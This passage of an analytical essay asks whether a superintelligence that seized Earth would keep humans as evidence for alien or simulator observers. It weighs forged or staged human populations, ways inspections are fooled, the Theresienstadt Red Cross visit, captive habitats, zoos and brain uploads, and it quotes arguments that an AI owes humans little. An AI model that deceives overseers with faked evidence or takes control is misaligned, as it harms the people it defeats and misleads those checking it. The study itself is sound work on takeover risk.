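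If the AI had altered what the humans wanted to say, they would tell an inspector that they were content, and they would mean it. Guaranteeing their safety or interviewing them alone would make no difference. The inspector might become suspicious if they never complained, since people in old novels and broadcasts complain a great deal, but the AI could leave in a realistic amount of complaining. Even if the inspector found that they were unlike their ancestors, people might have changed themselves over thousands of years, by using drugs or choosing their children's genes, and the inspector might not be able to find out who was responsible.

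### What forgery does to the evidence

In the earlier example where 999 trustworthy AIs and 900 others kept humans, finding humans raised an observer's estimate that an AI was trustworthy from 10 to about 53 per cent.

Now suppose that the remaining 8,100 untrustworthy AIs killed everyone and present fakes, which pass inspection 80 per cent of the time. That adds 6,480 convincing displays to the 1,899 real ones. Only 999 of these 8,379 displays belong to trustworthy AIs, so a convincing display raises the observer's estimate that the AI is trustworthy from 10 per cent to only about 12 per cent.

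| Chance that a fake passes | Fakes accepted | Displays that look real | Chance that an AI with such a display is trustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1,899 | 53% |
| 10% | 810 | 2,709 | 37% |
| 50% | 4,050 | 5,949 | 17% |
| 80% | 6,480 | 8,379 | 12% |
| 100% | 8,100 | 9,999 | 10% |

The fakes don't have to be very good to do damage, because so many AIs have a reason to try. At 80 per cent, the observer's estimate is also close to the 11 per cent it reached when nearly every AI, trustworthy or not, really did keep humans. The observer would learn about as little in both cases, but some 9,000 of the 10,000 AIs have living humans in the earlier case and fewer than 2,000 do in this one.

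The forum essay warns that the whole arrangement could fail if a remnant is easy to fake and hard to check. An AI may then decide to kill its makers and fabricate the evidence, since that takes fewer resources than keeping them. Other AIs will expect this and stop asking for evidence, which leaves an AI no reason to keep anybody for display. The essay admits that it has no strong response and calls this one of the weaker links in its argument.

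An AI would save very little by faking humans, though the essay gives that saving as the reason to do it. Even leaving humans the whole Earth would take only about a billionth of the AI's resources. Half of Turchin's 2 per cent gain from sparing humans comes from simulators, who would see through a fake, so an AI whose fakes always fooled aliens would still give up 1 per cent to save a billionth.

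Even an AI that had ruled out simulators would do better to keep real humans if a fake had more than a one in ten million chance of being detected. Living humans could also be dangerous, which would make faking more attractive. If guarding them raised the AI's chance of losing everything by 0.1 percentage points, keeping them would be worthwhile only if a fake had more than a 10 per cent chance of failing. Both thresholds depend on Turchin's guesses.

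However, many forgers would have no real remnant to show. An AI that killed everyone to win control of the Earth may as well try a fake. Such AIs could fill the universe with false displays even if keeping real humans takes almost no resources.

But observers would stop asking for evidence only if nearly every fake passed. When 80 per cent pass, 1,620 of the 8,100 forgers get caught, and an observer who asks avoids dealing with them. It should therefore keep asking, even though a convincing answer would reassure it very little. If no fake ever failed, asking would be pointless and aliens would give the AI no reason to keep humans, though simulators and rivals that had watched the takeover still would.

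### When silence counts against an AI

The forum essay's other consolation is that an AI that really has preserved its makers will want this to be as easy as possible to see, so it may welcome outside observers and build durable records. Economists have a precise version of this idea. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) summarises a 1981 result by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, who showed that someone with evidence will reveal all of it, even the unflattering parts, provided that they can prove any true claim.

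The sender in these models can be vague but can't lie. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) describes the rule as letting the sender name any set of possibilities that includes the truth. An AI that kept 500 people could say it had kept "somewhere between none and ten billion", but not that it had kept ten billion.

Suppose that observers grade AIs from 0 to 4 on how they treated their makers, that every grade is equally common, and that proving a grade takes no resources. If no AI offered proof, observers would give each one the average grade, 2. An AI that deserved a 3 or 4 would then do better to prove it. Once those AIs had done so, only AIs that deserved a 0, 1 or 2 would still be silent, so observers would grade silent AIs at 1. The AIs that deserved a 2 would then do better to offer proof, followed by those that deserved a 1. Economists call this unravelling, and it ends with observers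 assuming that any AI that offers no proof deserves a 0.

If this applied to AIs, an observer could ask for proof and treat a refusal as an admission of guilt, without having to catch anyone lying. But the result holds only if nobody can fake the evidence. If an AI that deserves a 0 can produce proof that it deserves a 4, observers learn nothing from the proof, and AIs with something to hide don't need to refuse.

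Even with proof that nobody can fake, unravelling fails if an AI might have no evidence and can't prove that it has none. An honest AI might have no evidence because its probes met the observer far from home or because it lost its records. Suppose that half of the AIs at each grade have no proof. AIs that could prove only a 0 or a 1 can then stay silent and hide among them, and observers should grade a silent AI at about 1.6. Observers would still hold silence against an AI, but much less.

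Expense matters less. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026), a theoretical paper about managers who must pay to disclose information, finds that the cost stops unravelling only if it is so high that some managers would do worse by paying to disclose than by revealing the worst possible information for free. An inspection of a habitat would probably take a trivial share of an AI's resources. However, the paper notes that outcomes with only partial disclosure may also be possible.

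*From Design to Disclosure* points out that Grossman and Milgrom also assumed every sender wants to move the observer's beliefs in the same direction. A company, for example, always wants buyers to think more highly of its product. An AI that suspects its observer might prefer ruthlessness doesn't know which impression to give, so it may stay silent even if it has nothing to hide.

### The Red Cross visit to Theresienstadt

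Human inspectors have had to judge a staged population. On 23 June 1944, the SS showed Theresienstadt, a ghetto for deported Jews in German-occupied Bohemia, to Maurice Rossel of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and two Danish officials. The Nazis wanted to discredit reports that they were murdering Europe's Jews.

According to an ICRC article, the organization first asked to enter Theresienstadt in September 1942, and the Nazi authorities postponed the visit five times in the last months of negotiation. They used the delay to prepare. holocaust.cz's *Embellishment and the visit of the International Committee of the Red Cross* describes new shops, cafés, a bandstand, a school that never held a lesson and a bank that issued worthless notes. The SS checked the route several times and banned disabled people from the streets. To make the town look less crowded, the SS deported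 7,503 people to Auschwitz between 16 and 18 May, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's encyclopedia article *Theresienstadt*.

The delegates could speak to Danish prisoners but were kept away from nearly all the others.

According to the historian Fracapane, the SS moved some of the Danes into better housing on the eve of the visit, told them how to behave, and threatened to deport anyone who revealed the real conditions. Paul Eppstein, a prisoner whom the SS made play the mayor, had a bruise under one eye when he gave the delegates false statistics.

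Rossel reported that conditions were acceptable. He also called Theresienstadt a "final camp", meaning that people were not normally sent on from there. But the SS had deported more than 7,000 people from the camp the month before, and it deported over 18,000 more to Auschwitz that autumn.

The USHMM thinks the inspectors believed the display partly because they expected starving people in the streets and armed police around the edge, as in the ghettos of occupied Poland. An alien inspector that expected to find cages and corpses in the habitat could make the same mistake and take their absence as proof of good treatment.

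The ICRC's article argues that Rossel saw through the staging. He repeatedly expressed astonishment in his report, made sarcastic remarks to his escorts, and took several photographs of a pointless fire drill. This interpretation depends on inferring his doubts from indirect signs, and Rossel refused to retract the report when film director Claude Lanzmann interviewed him in 1979. Whatever he privately thought, his report described the town that the SS had staged for him. The ICRC also had a reason to be careful, because it might have lost the chance to visit other camps if it had refused to send anyone. An observer who hopes to trade with an AI would have a similar reason not to look too closely.

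Private interviews might have helped. The ICRC explains that it always announced its visits to prisoner-of-war camps, which gave the guards time to tidy up, so it normally insisted on speaking to prisoners alone. Rossel couldn't do that at Theresienstadt. Even private interviews would have helped only if prisoners knew the truth, wanted to tell it, and trusted the SS not to punish them after Rossel left.

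The SS also kept prisoners from Theresienstadt in a "family camp" at Auschwitz-Birkenau, and made some of them write postdated postcards to relatives a few days before murdering them. Some historians believe the SS meant to show this camp to the Red Cross too, according to holocaust.cz. The SS killed about 7,000 people from the camp on the nights of 10 to 12 July, less than three weeks after Rossel's visit (Auschwitz Memorial, *The 60th anniversary of the „liquidation” of the Czech family camp*, 2004). If those historians are right, the prisoners were in greater danger once the SS no longer expected an inspection.

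### Who chooses the inspector

An observer that can't reach the habitat may have to rely on a report from someone else, such as another civilisation that has already inspected it but might depend on the AI for trade. A trial in the Indian state of Gujarat tested what happens when inspectors depend on those they inspect.

Factories in Gujarat, India, had to hire auditors to measure their pollution, and each factory chose and paid its own. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although true emissions were typically higher.

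The trial covered 473 factories in Ahmedabad and Surat. According to 3ie, which supports evaluations of development programmes, 233 of them entered a new system and the rest carried on as before. In the new system, the researchers randomly assigned auditors to factories and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent agencies rechecked some of the auditors' readings. In the second year, the auditors also earned a bonus for accuracy.

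The auditors in the new system reported more truthfully and falsely passed a much smaller share of factories as compliant. The factories then cut their pollution. The researchers changed several things at once, so the trial doesn't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, the fee or the rechecks.

The factories' response gives the display argument some support. In the forgery example, untrustworthy AIs benefited from fakes because most of them passed. If AIs expected inspectors whom they hadn't chosen and couldn't reward, more of them might find it simpler to keep real people. But the rechecks in Gujarat worked because an independent agency could measure smoke from the same chimney, whereas an AI that controls a whole solar system also controls what the second inspector sees.

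### What an AI in full control could offer

These cases suggest several requirements for an inspection that observers could trust. An AI that wanted to be believed could meet some of them by giving permission, but others require something to be outside its control.

| Requirement | Could an AI in full control meet it? |
|---|---|
| The observer chooses and pays the inspector | Yes, but the AI could tamper with the inspector or its instruments after it arrived |
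| The inspector can go anywhere and speak to anyone alone | Partly, since the AI could open every door but couldn't easily prove that it wasn't listening |
| The AI has no time to prepare | No, because it would probably see visitors coming for years |
| Inspectors can stay permanently | Yes |
| Witnesses can leave with the inspector | Yes, if it gives up control of them |
| Some records come from outside the AI's control | No, unless old signals or light reached the observer directly |
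| The inspector can compare the people with unaltered humans | No, unless the observer has its own record of what humans were like |

Permanent inspectors would make up for some of the lost surprise. A false town is harder to maintain for centuries than for an eight-hour visit, and people recreated for the inspectors would have to go on living, having children and remembering things consistently. Letting witnesses leave would protect them from threats like those the SS made to the Danish prisoners, unless the AI kept their families behind.

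An AI could also start keeping evidence before it knew who would examine it. For example, from the day it took over, it could let people broadcast freely from their habitat. The broadcast would travel outward at the speed of light, so the AI could never recall or edit it. An AI faking this record would have to start immediately, without knowing what its audience would like, and keep the story consistent for millions of years. It couldn't wait until it met aliens and then invent creators who resembled them, or pass off newly grown people as survivors.

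A superintelligence might still manage a forgery on that scale, but to convince another superintelligence, it might have to simulate a human society in such detail that the simulated people had lives of their own. It would then have kept a remnant of a kind. The broadcast also wouldn't expose the other two kinds of staging, in which the AI selects people who are content or alters people to make them so. Those people would sincerely praise the AI even if they could speak freely for a million years.

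## Would a small surviving population count as good treatment?

Suppose an AI took over the Earth, eight billion people died, and the AI keeps the remaining ten thousand in a sealed habitat. An inspector has ruled out any staging. The AI hasn't altered the survivors or picked out the docile ones, and it answers questions honestly. The survivors are healthy and well fed, and can do as they like inside the habitat, but they can't leave. The AI controls their air and water and decides how many children they may have.

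The inspector knows all the facts and still has to decide whether they amount to good treatment.

### Compared with what?

The habitat looks best when compared with extinction. Turchin makes that comparison when he ranks the outcomes he hopes for, from a small surviving group as the lowest level of AI safety to a future of unlimited value as the highest. By this standard, the AI gets credit for ten thousand survivors, or one for every 800,000 people alive before.

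How much credit the AI deserves for sparing a small population depends on what is bad about extinction. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, separates going extinct, the process in which people die, from being extinct, the condition that follows. On what Torres calls equivalence views, only the process can be bad, so killing all but ten thousand people is almost exactly as bad as killing everyone. On further-loss views, being extinct is also bad, because it rules out everything people might have gone on to do. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought the difference between 99 per cent of people dying and all of them dying was much greater than the difference between peace and 99 per cent dying. An observer who agreed with him might give the AI a lot of credit for sparing the last ten thousand people.

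That reasoning assumes the survivors have a future. Some of the writers Torres describes measure the loss in possible people, as many as 10⁴⁵ per century in the Milky Way if humanity spread through it and ran vast simulations. If the AI held the population at ten thousand forever, nearly all of those people would still never exist. Even an observer who followed Parfit would want to know whether the AI will ever let the population grow.

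The ten thousand may be healthier and safer than most people in the twenty-first century were before the AI, but those people could travel, and many could vote. The first generation has also lost its homes and nearly everyone it knew. Later generations never had that earlier life to lose, and they wouldn't exist if the AI hadn't kept their ancestors. People sometimes defend farming in the same way, because a cow would never have lived if nobody ate beef, but a farmer can bring an animal into the world and still treat it badly.

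The habitat looks worst next to what the AI could have provided, because saving everybody would have taken so little.

### Why the low cost counts against the AI

By Turchin's figures, each extra person would have needed about 10 tonnes of material, which is less than 1 part in 10²¹ of the solid matter within easy reach. The AI in the example built one habitat when it could have built 800,000. An AI that saved nobody could claim that it never thought of saving people or didn't know how, but this one had already built a habitat that kept people alive in space. It can't expect much praise for saving so few people when it could easily have saved many more.

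The AI let people die when it could have kept them alive for 10 tonnes of rock each, so a weaker civilisation should expect that, if it ever falls into the AI's power, the AI would let its people die to save a similar amount.

The size of the population is also evidence of the AI's motive. If the AI cared even slightly about each person, it would probably have kept far more than ten thousand, since that would take few resources. If it only wanted something to show visitors, it would have stopped at whatever number it thought they would accept. A small, well-kept population is therefore better evidence that the AI wanted to impress visitors than that it was kind. It would also fit an AI that cares about humans as a collector cares about beetles, and wants some of each kind.

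An AI that expected observers to reason this way would have a strong motive to save everyone once it was secure. The best replies in its defense begin with the period before then.

Saving the people who died may have been difficult or risky for the AI. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* explains that a weaker AI is likely to kill a larger share of people, because it would find it harder to ensure victory without doing so. Other AIs might also kill many people in failed attempts to seize power, and only ten thousand might be left when the eventual winner takes over. The winner has a good excuse for deaths its rivals caused, but the struggle explains its own killings without excusing them, because it chose to take over. Those killings would show an observer who might one day stand in its way that it is willing to kill when it benefits from doing so.

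This reply can also be checked against the population's later growth. If the ten thousand had been free to multiply after the war and had grown by 1 per cent a year, they would have numbered eight billion again in a little under 1,400 years. The war would not explain why an AI still had only ten thousand people after a million years.

The AI could instead say that people are dangerous in large numbers. *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence*, a forum post that argues the AI's side against the 2023 letter, claims that humans would never stop plotting against a machine that ruled them. Factories depend on long supply chains, which rebels could cut, while the rebels need only clean water, shelter and food. The post accepts that there are some good reasons to keep humans, but argues that a few thousand would supply every benefit the 2023 letter promises. They could live in a space habitat, where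 the AI could shut off the life support or release sedatives if they caused trouble.

But if one sealed habitat of ten thousand people is safe, 800,000 separate ones should be nearly as safe, and together they would hold everybody. Earlier estimates suggested that guarding them all would take very few resources. The danger is a better excuse for the period when the AI was still moving people off the Earth, but for that period it is the same as the argument about the struggle.

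The AI might also have come to regret killing billions when it was young and knew less, as Turchin warns. An observer about to deal with the AI has good reason to care more about its present character than its past. However, an AI that regretted the deaths would presumably treat the survivors better. It could let the population grow, give people a planet and hand over the controls to their air supply, all with a trivial share of what it owns. If it has expressed regret but done none of this, the observer has little reason to believe it.

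*An Appeal to AI Superintelligence* argues that the AI owed people nothing. Humans eat animals, keep them in enclosures and sterilise their pets, and nobody thinks that conserving the three-toed sloth means supporting a billion sloths. An AI that kept a few thousand people would be treating them as humans treat other species. If some aliens objected, the paper suggests, the AI could ally itself with other machines that had escaped their makers.

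### What different observers would ask

An observer concerned with welfare would ask how well people's lives go. It would judge the habitat good if it counted only the people living there, and bad if it counted all eight billion humans. Biological aliens who know what hunger and pain are like might judge the AI this way, and so might a simulator testing its kindness.

A concern for welfare may not protect humans. A commenter on Greenblatt's essay gave only a 5 to 10 per cent chance that an AI would spare people because of aliens. The commenter thought the aliens would have to be kind in a very particular way, and regret the absence of humans so much that a trillion happy beings elsewhere couldn't make up for it. An observer who only added up happiness would be just as pleased if the AI had killed everyone and bred happy creatures of its own design. Humans benefit only if the observer cares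 how the AI treated those already living.

A trader would be more interested in rights. Sparing ten thousand people does little to answer the 2023 letter's point about property, because the AI still took almost everything that anyone owned. By ordinary rules, the survivors would inherit the Earth from everyone who died, but the AI has given them one habitat. A sealed habitat also does not meet the wider plea in Chakrabarti's *Epistle to the Successor*, which covers other life on Earth.

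Whether the survivors govern themselves also matters. One early reader of Turchin's letter, whose comment he printed at the end of it, worried less about extinction than about everyone becoming cattle, who might live in luxury but would have no power over their own future. An AI could meet much of this worry by letting the residents make their own laws and run their own life support. This would use no extra material, but the AI would give up some control. Observers who expect to become weaker than the AI should care about this most, because comfortable captivity may be the best they could hope for if it defeated them. The ageing AIs in Assadi's argument, who want a rule that protects anyone who has lost power, would also look at whether the survivors kept their property and their government.

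An alien AI that still serves its makers may use a simpler test, which is whether the AI from Earth did what *its* makers wanted. A parent AI deciding whether to trust its child could use the same test. The AI in the example has already failed it, since its makers presumably didn't want it to take over, but some failures are worse than others. Suppose it had offered people a lottery beforehand, in which each person had a 1 in 800,000 chance of a place in the habitat and the losers would die. Many would prefer this to certain extinction, but I doubt that many would call it good treatment.

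Turchin's letter lists the properties he wants from what he calls minimal benevolence, a world that is all right to live in without being the best possible. He offers them as hints for an AI that can't work out what real benevolence would be. The habitat does badly on most of them.

| Turchin's hint | The ten thousand in the habitat |
|---|---|
| The AI prevents human deaths | At most for the people it kept |
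| Medicine can cure ageing and illness | Yes, if the AI shares its medicine |
| Humanity doesn't die out, and civilisation survives | Humanity survives for now, and very little of its civilisation does |
| Nobody suffers unbearably | Possibly, inside the habitat |
| People are free to do what they want, within the limits above | Only inside the walls |
| Most people now living would call it benevolent and not hell | Doubtful, since nearly all of them would be dead |
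| Other superintelligent AIs would agree | Unknown, and the AI is counting on it |
| The AI doesn't rewrite minds against people's will | Yes, by assumption |
| The world resembles the present one without its worst features | No |
| The AI doesn't look for loopholes in the list | No, if it applies the list only to the people it kept |

The obvious loophole is that an AI could much more easily give everyone left medicine and freedom from pain after killing 799,999 of every 800,000 people.

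Other observers, such as alien scientists or a civilisation that treats inhabited planets as nature reserves, might care mainly that the species or its culture survives. They would be the easiest to satisfy, but ten thousand people might not be enough even for them. Torres notes that estimates of the minimum viable population, the number of people needed to maintain enough genetic diversity, run from 150 to 40,000. An AI could make a smaller number work by arranging who has children with whom, but an observer concerned with rights would hate that. Human culture would do worse than the species, since people speak some 7,000 languages and ten thousand people could keep only a few in daily use.

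### What zoos do for animals

Soares has said that a rogue superintelligence would, at best, reduce humanity to something like zoo animals. A Reddit user quoted by Turchin suggested that an AI might instead treat people as wildlife, livestock, working animals or pets, but people don't keep any of these mainly to show to strangers. The philosopher Dale Jamieson's *Against Zoos* (1985) defines zoos as public parks that display animals, mainly for recreation or education. A habitat kept for display is closer to a zoo, except that the AI would care more about impressing its visitors than entertaining them.

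Defenders of zoos used to talk about education and now often talk about conservation. Faunalytics' *Can Zoos Be Redeemed?* summarises an article by the ecologist Carl Safina, who thinks zoos have a vital place in conservation. In *Conservation by Captive Breeding*, Richard Fitter names Père David's deer, the European bison, Przewalski's horse and the Arabian oryx among the species that captive breeding has helped most. Anyone who thinks a species is worth saving should be glad of these successes.

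It is less clear that the deer should be glad. Faunalytics' *Zoos Face a Crisis of Conscience* reports that the conservation defence of zoos appeals to the welfare and survival of the species, not of the individual animals in the cages. The interests of a species and its members can differ greatly. *Zoo issue isn't individual vs. species*, by the editor of the animal-advocacy newspaper Animal People, describes how Granby Zoo in Quebec imported a baby gorilla from Cameroon in the early 1980s, supposedly for captive breeding. According to the editor, the zoo kept her alone, with only human visitors for company. The International Primate Protection League asked how killing a whole group of gorillas to capture one infant could help the species survive, and never got an answer. The AI in the example has done much the same to humans. Its defence has to be that the ten thousand would have died anyway,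 but they would have died only because of the AI.

There is also a case that individual animals do better in zoos. *For the Good of the Species*, a Los Angeles Times article, says that zoo animals live longer, eat carefully balanced food, and have their toenails clipped and their cataracts removed. It adds that there is no evidence that even the cleverest animals know they are captive. That last point doesn't help the AI's case, because the people in the habitat know they are captive and know what happened to everyone else.

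Jamieson's later essay, *Zoos Revisited*, accepts that captive breeding has a role but, according to a university's teaching notes on it, considers that role too marginal to overcome the presumption against keeping animals captive. He also argues that zoo animals evolve away from their wild ancestors, so a zoo preserves a semi-domesticated version of the species it set out to save. After a million years in a habitat, humans might be semi-domesticated too, even if the AI never directly altered anyone's brain, because people who coped badly with confinement would have had fewer children.

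Fitter's view of captive breeding wouldn't do much to support the AI's case either. He calls it "only a second best", essential when a species can't be preserved in the wild. But humans could have gone on living on Earth, and the AI would have given up very little by letting them.

The comparison with zoos is too hard on the AI in one respect. People care about the survival of their families, languages and religions, and some would accept a confined life to carry them on. A gorilla can't care whether there will be gorillas in a thousand years, so saving its species can't benefit it in the way that saving humanity could benefit the people in the habitat. The AI would still have to ask those people whether they accept confinement, and let them act on their answer.

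Jamieson's strongest argument for this subject is that a zoo gives its visitors a false idea of their place in nature, because the animals "are there at our pleasure, to be used for our purposes". That passage closes his 1985 essay, and the blog post *Dale Jamieson on the Immorality of Zoos* (2004) reproduces it. A visitor to the AI's habitat would likewise see humans there at the AI's pleasure, for the AI's purposes. If the visitor were weaker than the AI, it might conclude that the AI keeps its inferiors in enclosures, and arm itself in response.

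### Daily life in a display

An AI that keeps people for display has no reason to provide anything beyond what an observer might check. An observer can easily check food, housing, life expectancy and population size, but would find it harder to tell whether people are lonely, bored or still grieving.

The AI might provide for those needs anyway, because it doesn't know how thorough its inspectors will be. It would probably be generous with anything that requires only resources.

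The AI would be much less generous with anything that reduces its control. Privacy and travel make people harder to guard. Powerful computers would let them build a rival, and real self-government might produce a faction that told visitors to attack the AI. Jamieson points out that the purposes people give for zoos, such as preservation, research, amusement and education, often conflict, so a single zoo can't serve all of them. The habitat has a similar problem, because what makes people easy to display and guard also makes their lives worse.

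Riots, suicides or a falling birth rate would also look bad to an inspector, so an AI that kept humans as proof of good treatment would have a motive to stop them even if people had good reasons for what they were doing. A parent might worry about an unhappy child and try to find out why, but the AI would only need to keep people's unhappiness from showing.

The habitat might not last. It would use too little material for the AI to shut it down to save resources, but the AI might do so because of the danger the residents posed. If they posed a one-in-a-billion threat even under guard, the AI would shut the habitat down once it thought the chance of the habitat mattering to any observer had fallen below one in a billion. The AI might reach that point after exploring for millions of years and finding nobody, if it had also concluded that it wasn't in a simulation. An AI that sticks to plans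 made before it knew its situation might keep the habitat anyway. Otherwise, the residents could die without warning, for reasons unrelated to anything they had done.

### Whether to ask for survival at all

An early commenter on the 2023 letter feared that pleading with an AI to preserve humanity might replace the risk of extinction with the risk of vast suffering. They saw nothing in the letter's arguments that would lead an AI to maintain lives worth living, though they were unsure whether the letter would make either risk worse.

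If the people kept alive have bad lives, even a tiny habitat could eventually contain more misery than the takeover caused. If ten thousand people live there at a time, for 80 years each, it will have held 125 million people after a million years and 12.5 billion after a hundred million, which is more than the number who died in the takeover.

Observers who care about humans could also make things worse for them. Greenblatt mentions that an AI might harm people to carry out a threat, either its own or one that another system had hired it to carry out, and that the results would probably be worse than death. He thinks this is unlikely. But the display argument relies partly on powerful aliens who would be upset by the mistreatment of humans, and humans would be useful as hostages only against such aliens. An observer who only wants to know what the AI is like wouldn't make concessions to protect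 humans, so the AI would have no reason to threaten them.

The contrary view is that survivors, unlike the dead, can still hope for something better. The AI might change its mind, a kinder civilisation might buy the captives' freedom, or the captives might persuade their keeper to give them more room. The forum essay on preserving progenitors cautiously agrees. It grants that a long and joyless captivity might be worse than a quick end, but says survival is arguably less bad than extinction, and possibly a stepping stone if people keep any influence over what comes next. Turchin is more optimistic, writing in a letter he appended to his own that even life as a lab rat might feel like living in an extremely interesting and beautiful simulation.

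The answer depends on whether the survivors have any influence. If they don't, they have no hope of their lives improving with time, because the AI has no reason to improve conditions that already satisfy its observers. Chakrabarti thought the 2023 letter focused too narrowly on killing, and added warnings about totalitarian dystopias to his own version. Asking for decent conditions seems wiser than asking only for survival, though an AI that ignores one request may well ignore the other.

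The most valuable condition might be that residents can choose to die and can choose not to have children. The habitat would then last only as long as enough of them thought it worthwhile, which would limit the suffering in it. But Turchin's first hint is that the AI should prevent human deaths, and an AI that applied it strictly would not let residents choose to die.

Some observers would also object to letting the population die out by choice. On the equivalence views that Torres describes, there is nothing bad about a species ending because its members freely decide to have no children. But the utilitarian Henry Sidgwick called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes". If the AI expected to meet an observer who agreed with Sidgwick, it would have a reason to force the last ten thousand people to keep having children.

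## Would stored brain data or simulated people count as keeping humanity?

An AI could avoid the trouble of governing ten thousand captives in a habitat by keeping no living people. It could instead scan the brains of all eight billion people and store the data in an archive that might weigh no more than a few kilograms. The scans would never be unhappy or dangerous, but it isn't obvious that they would count as people.

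*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario from 2025 about how AI might develop, has a "race" ending much like this. An American AI and a Chinese one, both secretly misaligned, design a joint successor called Consensus-1, which their governments believe will keep the peace. People live in luxury until mid-2030, when the AI wants the land they are using and releases biological weapons that kill most of them within hours. Drones kill the survivors. Robots then scan the victims' brains and store the copies "for future study or revival".

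Consensus-1 keeps the brain scans alongside genomes of animals and plants, much as a museum keeps specimens, and not to impress an audience. AI 2027 says there are good theoretical reasons to expect no aliens for another fifty million light years beyond the edge of the galaxy. But if aliens did arrive and ask about its makers, the AI would have little else to show them.

### Scans that nobody runs

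A stored scan doesn't think or feel anything, so the AI can't be kind or cruel to it. An observer who looks at the archive won't find anyone being treated well or badly.

Somebody could still use the archive to bring people back, which is why Turchin asks an AI that insists on killing everyone to do it "in a reversible way". He advises the AI to wait as long as it can, kill painlessly, and consider reviving people once matter or computing is less scarce. He also suggests that it let a quantum random-number generator give humanity a very small chance of being spared. If every quantum outcome happens in some world, people would live on in a few of them.

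Killing is reversible only if the stored data is good enough, and scientists don't know how good it must be. *Replication Ethics* (2017) points out that nobody knows whether a description of neurons and their connections is enough to explain how a brain works. In a survey by brain preservation researchers, the median neuroscientist gave a 40 per cent chance that long-term memories would survive in a well-preserved brain. Doctors typically gave a 25 per cent chance that anyone could ever revive a patient preserved this way. Those questions concerned preserved brains, not scans. A superintelligence would presumably do better than today's doctors, but it couldn't recover anything the scan had missed.

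Somebody also has to use the data to revive people. If a person could be revived but never is, their death is no different for them from any other death. An AI that keeps an archive for display has no reason to revive anyone until an observer asks. Turchin's guesses imply about a 1 per cent chance that aliens turn up and that preserving humans makes a difference to them. Even if those aliens always insisted on revival, a person in the archive would have only about a 1 per cent chance of being revived because of them.

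In a forum exchange, Turchin proposed that people who commit to simulating rogue AIs, as Nelson did, should state that an AI which merely freezes all humans is not friendly. This is consistent with his letter, since someone can beg a murderer to be gentle without approving of the murder. But an AI that gets no reward for freezing people has no more reason to freeze them than to burn them. Testers could address this by extending Matolcsi's sliding scale to give a small reward for an archive and a much larger one for living people.

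An AI could ask people for consent before scanning them, and some would agree. A few people already pay to have their brains preserved after death. Consensus-1 instead scanned people it had just killed.

### Running the copies

Suppose the AI does run the scans, and eight billion simulated people wake up in a virtual world. An observer would then have to find out whether they feel anything and whether they are the people who died. *Replication Ethics* treats these as separate questions. A working copy of a brain on a computer is not necessarily conscious, and even a conscious copy may not be the person whose brain it copies.

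Functionalists think that a mind depends on what its parts do, not on what they are made of. On this view, if electronic parts play the same roles as neurons, the simulated person thinks and feels as the original did. The philosopher John Searle objected that a computer simulation of a rainstorm leaves nobody drenched, and he saw no more reason to think that a simulation of understanding understands anything. Functionalists reply that a simulated calculation is a real calculation, and that thinking may be more like calculation than like rain.

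If Searle is right, nobody benefits from a virtual paradise or suffers in a virtual hell. If the functionalists are right, the AI is responsible for eight billion lives, which it could make far better or far worse than any life on Earth because it controls everything that happens in them. Asking the simulated people wouldn't settle the dispute, because an exact copy of someone who believed she had feelings would say she had them whether or not she did.

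Parfit considers whether the copies are the original people in one of his best-known examples. He imagines a machine that scans a traveller on Earth, destroys the body and builds an exact replica on Mars. *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (2014) quotes his account of how readers of science fiction react to such machines. Some think this is merely the fastest way to travel. Others "believe that, when I press the green button, I die", and that the person on Mars is someone else.

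Anyone who thinks a person is a living body, or at least a living brain, must conclude that the traveller dies. On this view, the AI killed eight billion people and then made eight billion new people with their memories.

The main rival view is that a person survives through psychological continuity, which means someone later has memories, intentions and a character that derive from theirs in the right way. On this view, the traveller arrives safely, and the people in the archive come back when the AI runs their scans. Multiple copies are awkward for this view. If the AI runs one scan twice, both copies remember the same childhood, but they are two people, so they can't both be the original person.

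Parfit argued that psychological connection, which he called relation R, matters in survival, rather than identity. Someone can have that connection to two successors at once. He concluded that being destroyed and replicated is about as good as ordinary survival. If he is right, an AI that simulates everyone has kept nearly everything people have reason to want from their own survival, even if the process counts as death.

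Many people who write about uploading believe a person would survive if surgeons replaced the brain with artificial parts a little at a time, but not if a machine scanned the brain, destroyed it and started a copy elsewhere. Wiley and Koene (2015), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, argue that the two methods are equivalent as far as personal identity goes.

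Surgeons replacing a patient's neurons could work faster and faster, from a million a day to a million a second to the whole brain in a second, and it is hard to name the speed at which the patient begins to die. A critic can answer that many real differences have no sharp boundary, since a man who loses one hair at a time does eventually go bald. An AI that wanted to satisfy such critics could replace people's brains slowly, with their permission, while they went on with their lives.

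Few observers would be certain about any of this. As an illustration, an observer might give a 70 per cent chance that simulated minds are conscious and, if they are, a 50 per cent chance that they are the people who died. It should then see a 35 per cent chance that the AI saved everyone and a 65 per cent chance that it killed them. Keeping people's bodies alive would have removed the doubt. Greenblatt estimates that this takes more resources than keeping only uploads, but still a tiny share of what the AI could eventually own. A weaker civilisation would want to know that an AI that simulated people without asking them was willing to run a 65 per cent risk of killing everyone when it could have avoided that risk with so few of its resources.

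*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* largely avoids the metaphysics by letting each person's own view decide whether uploading counts as death. Greenblatt doesn't count it as death if the person consented to it or would be fine with it on reflection. He does count it as death if they would object on reflection, even if only because they strongly dislike what happens to them afterwards. The same procedure could therefore count as death for some people and not others, and otherwise acceptable uploads could count as deaths if the AI ran a miserable virtual world.

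An observer might try to apply Greenblatt's test by asking the copies. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025) surveys people who work on preserving the dying for possible revival. One respondent thought that a faithful copy of someone enthusiastic about surviving this way would be enthusiastic too, while a copy of someone with philosophical doubts would be unhappy to learn that it was a copy, unless the original had made peace with the possibility.

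If that is right, a copy's opinion is poor evidence that the original survived but good evidence of whether the original would have agreed. Copies' opinions might also expose tampering. If half of humanity had opposed uploading but every copy was delighted, the observer should suspect that the AI had edited the copies. If an AI rewired everybody's brain to make them approve of it, Greenblatt would count that as killing them.

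### New beings that resemble humans

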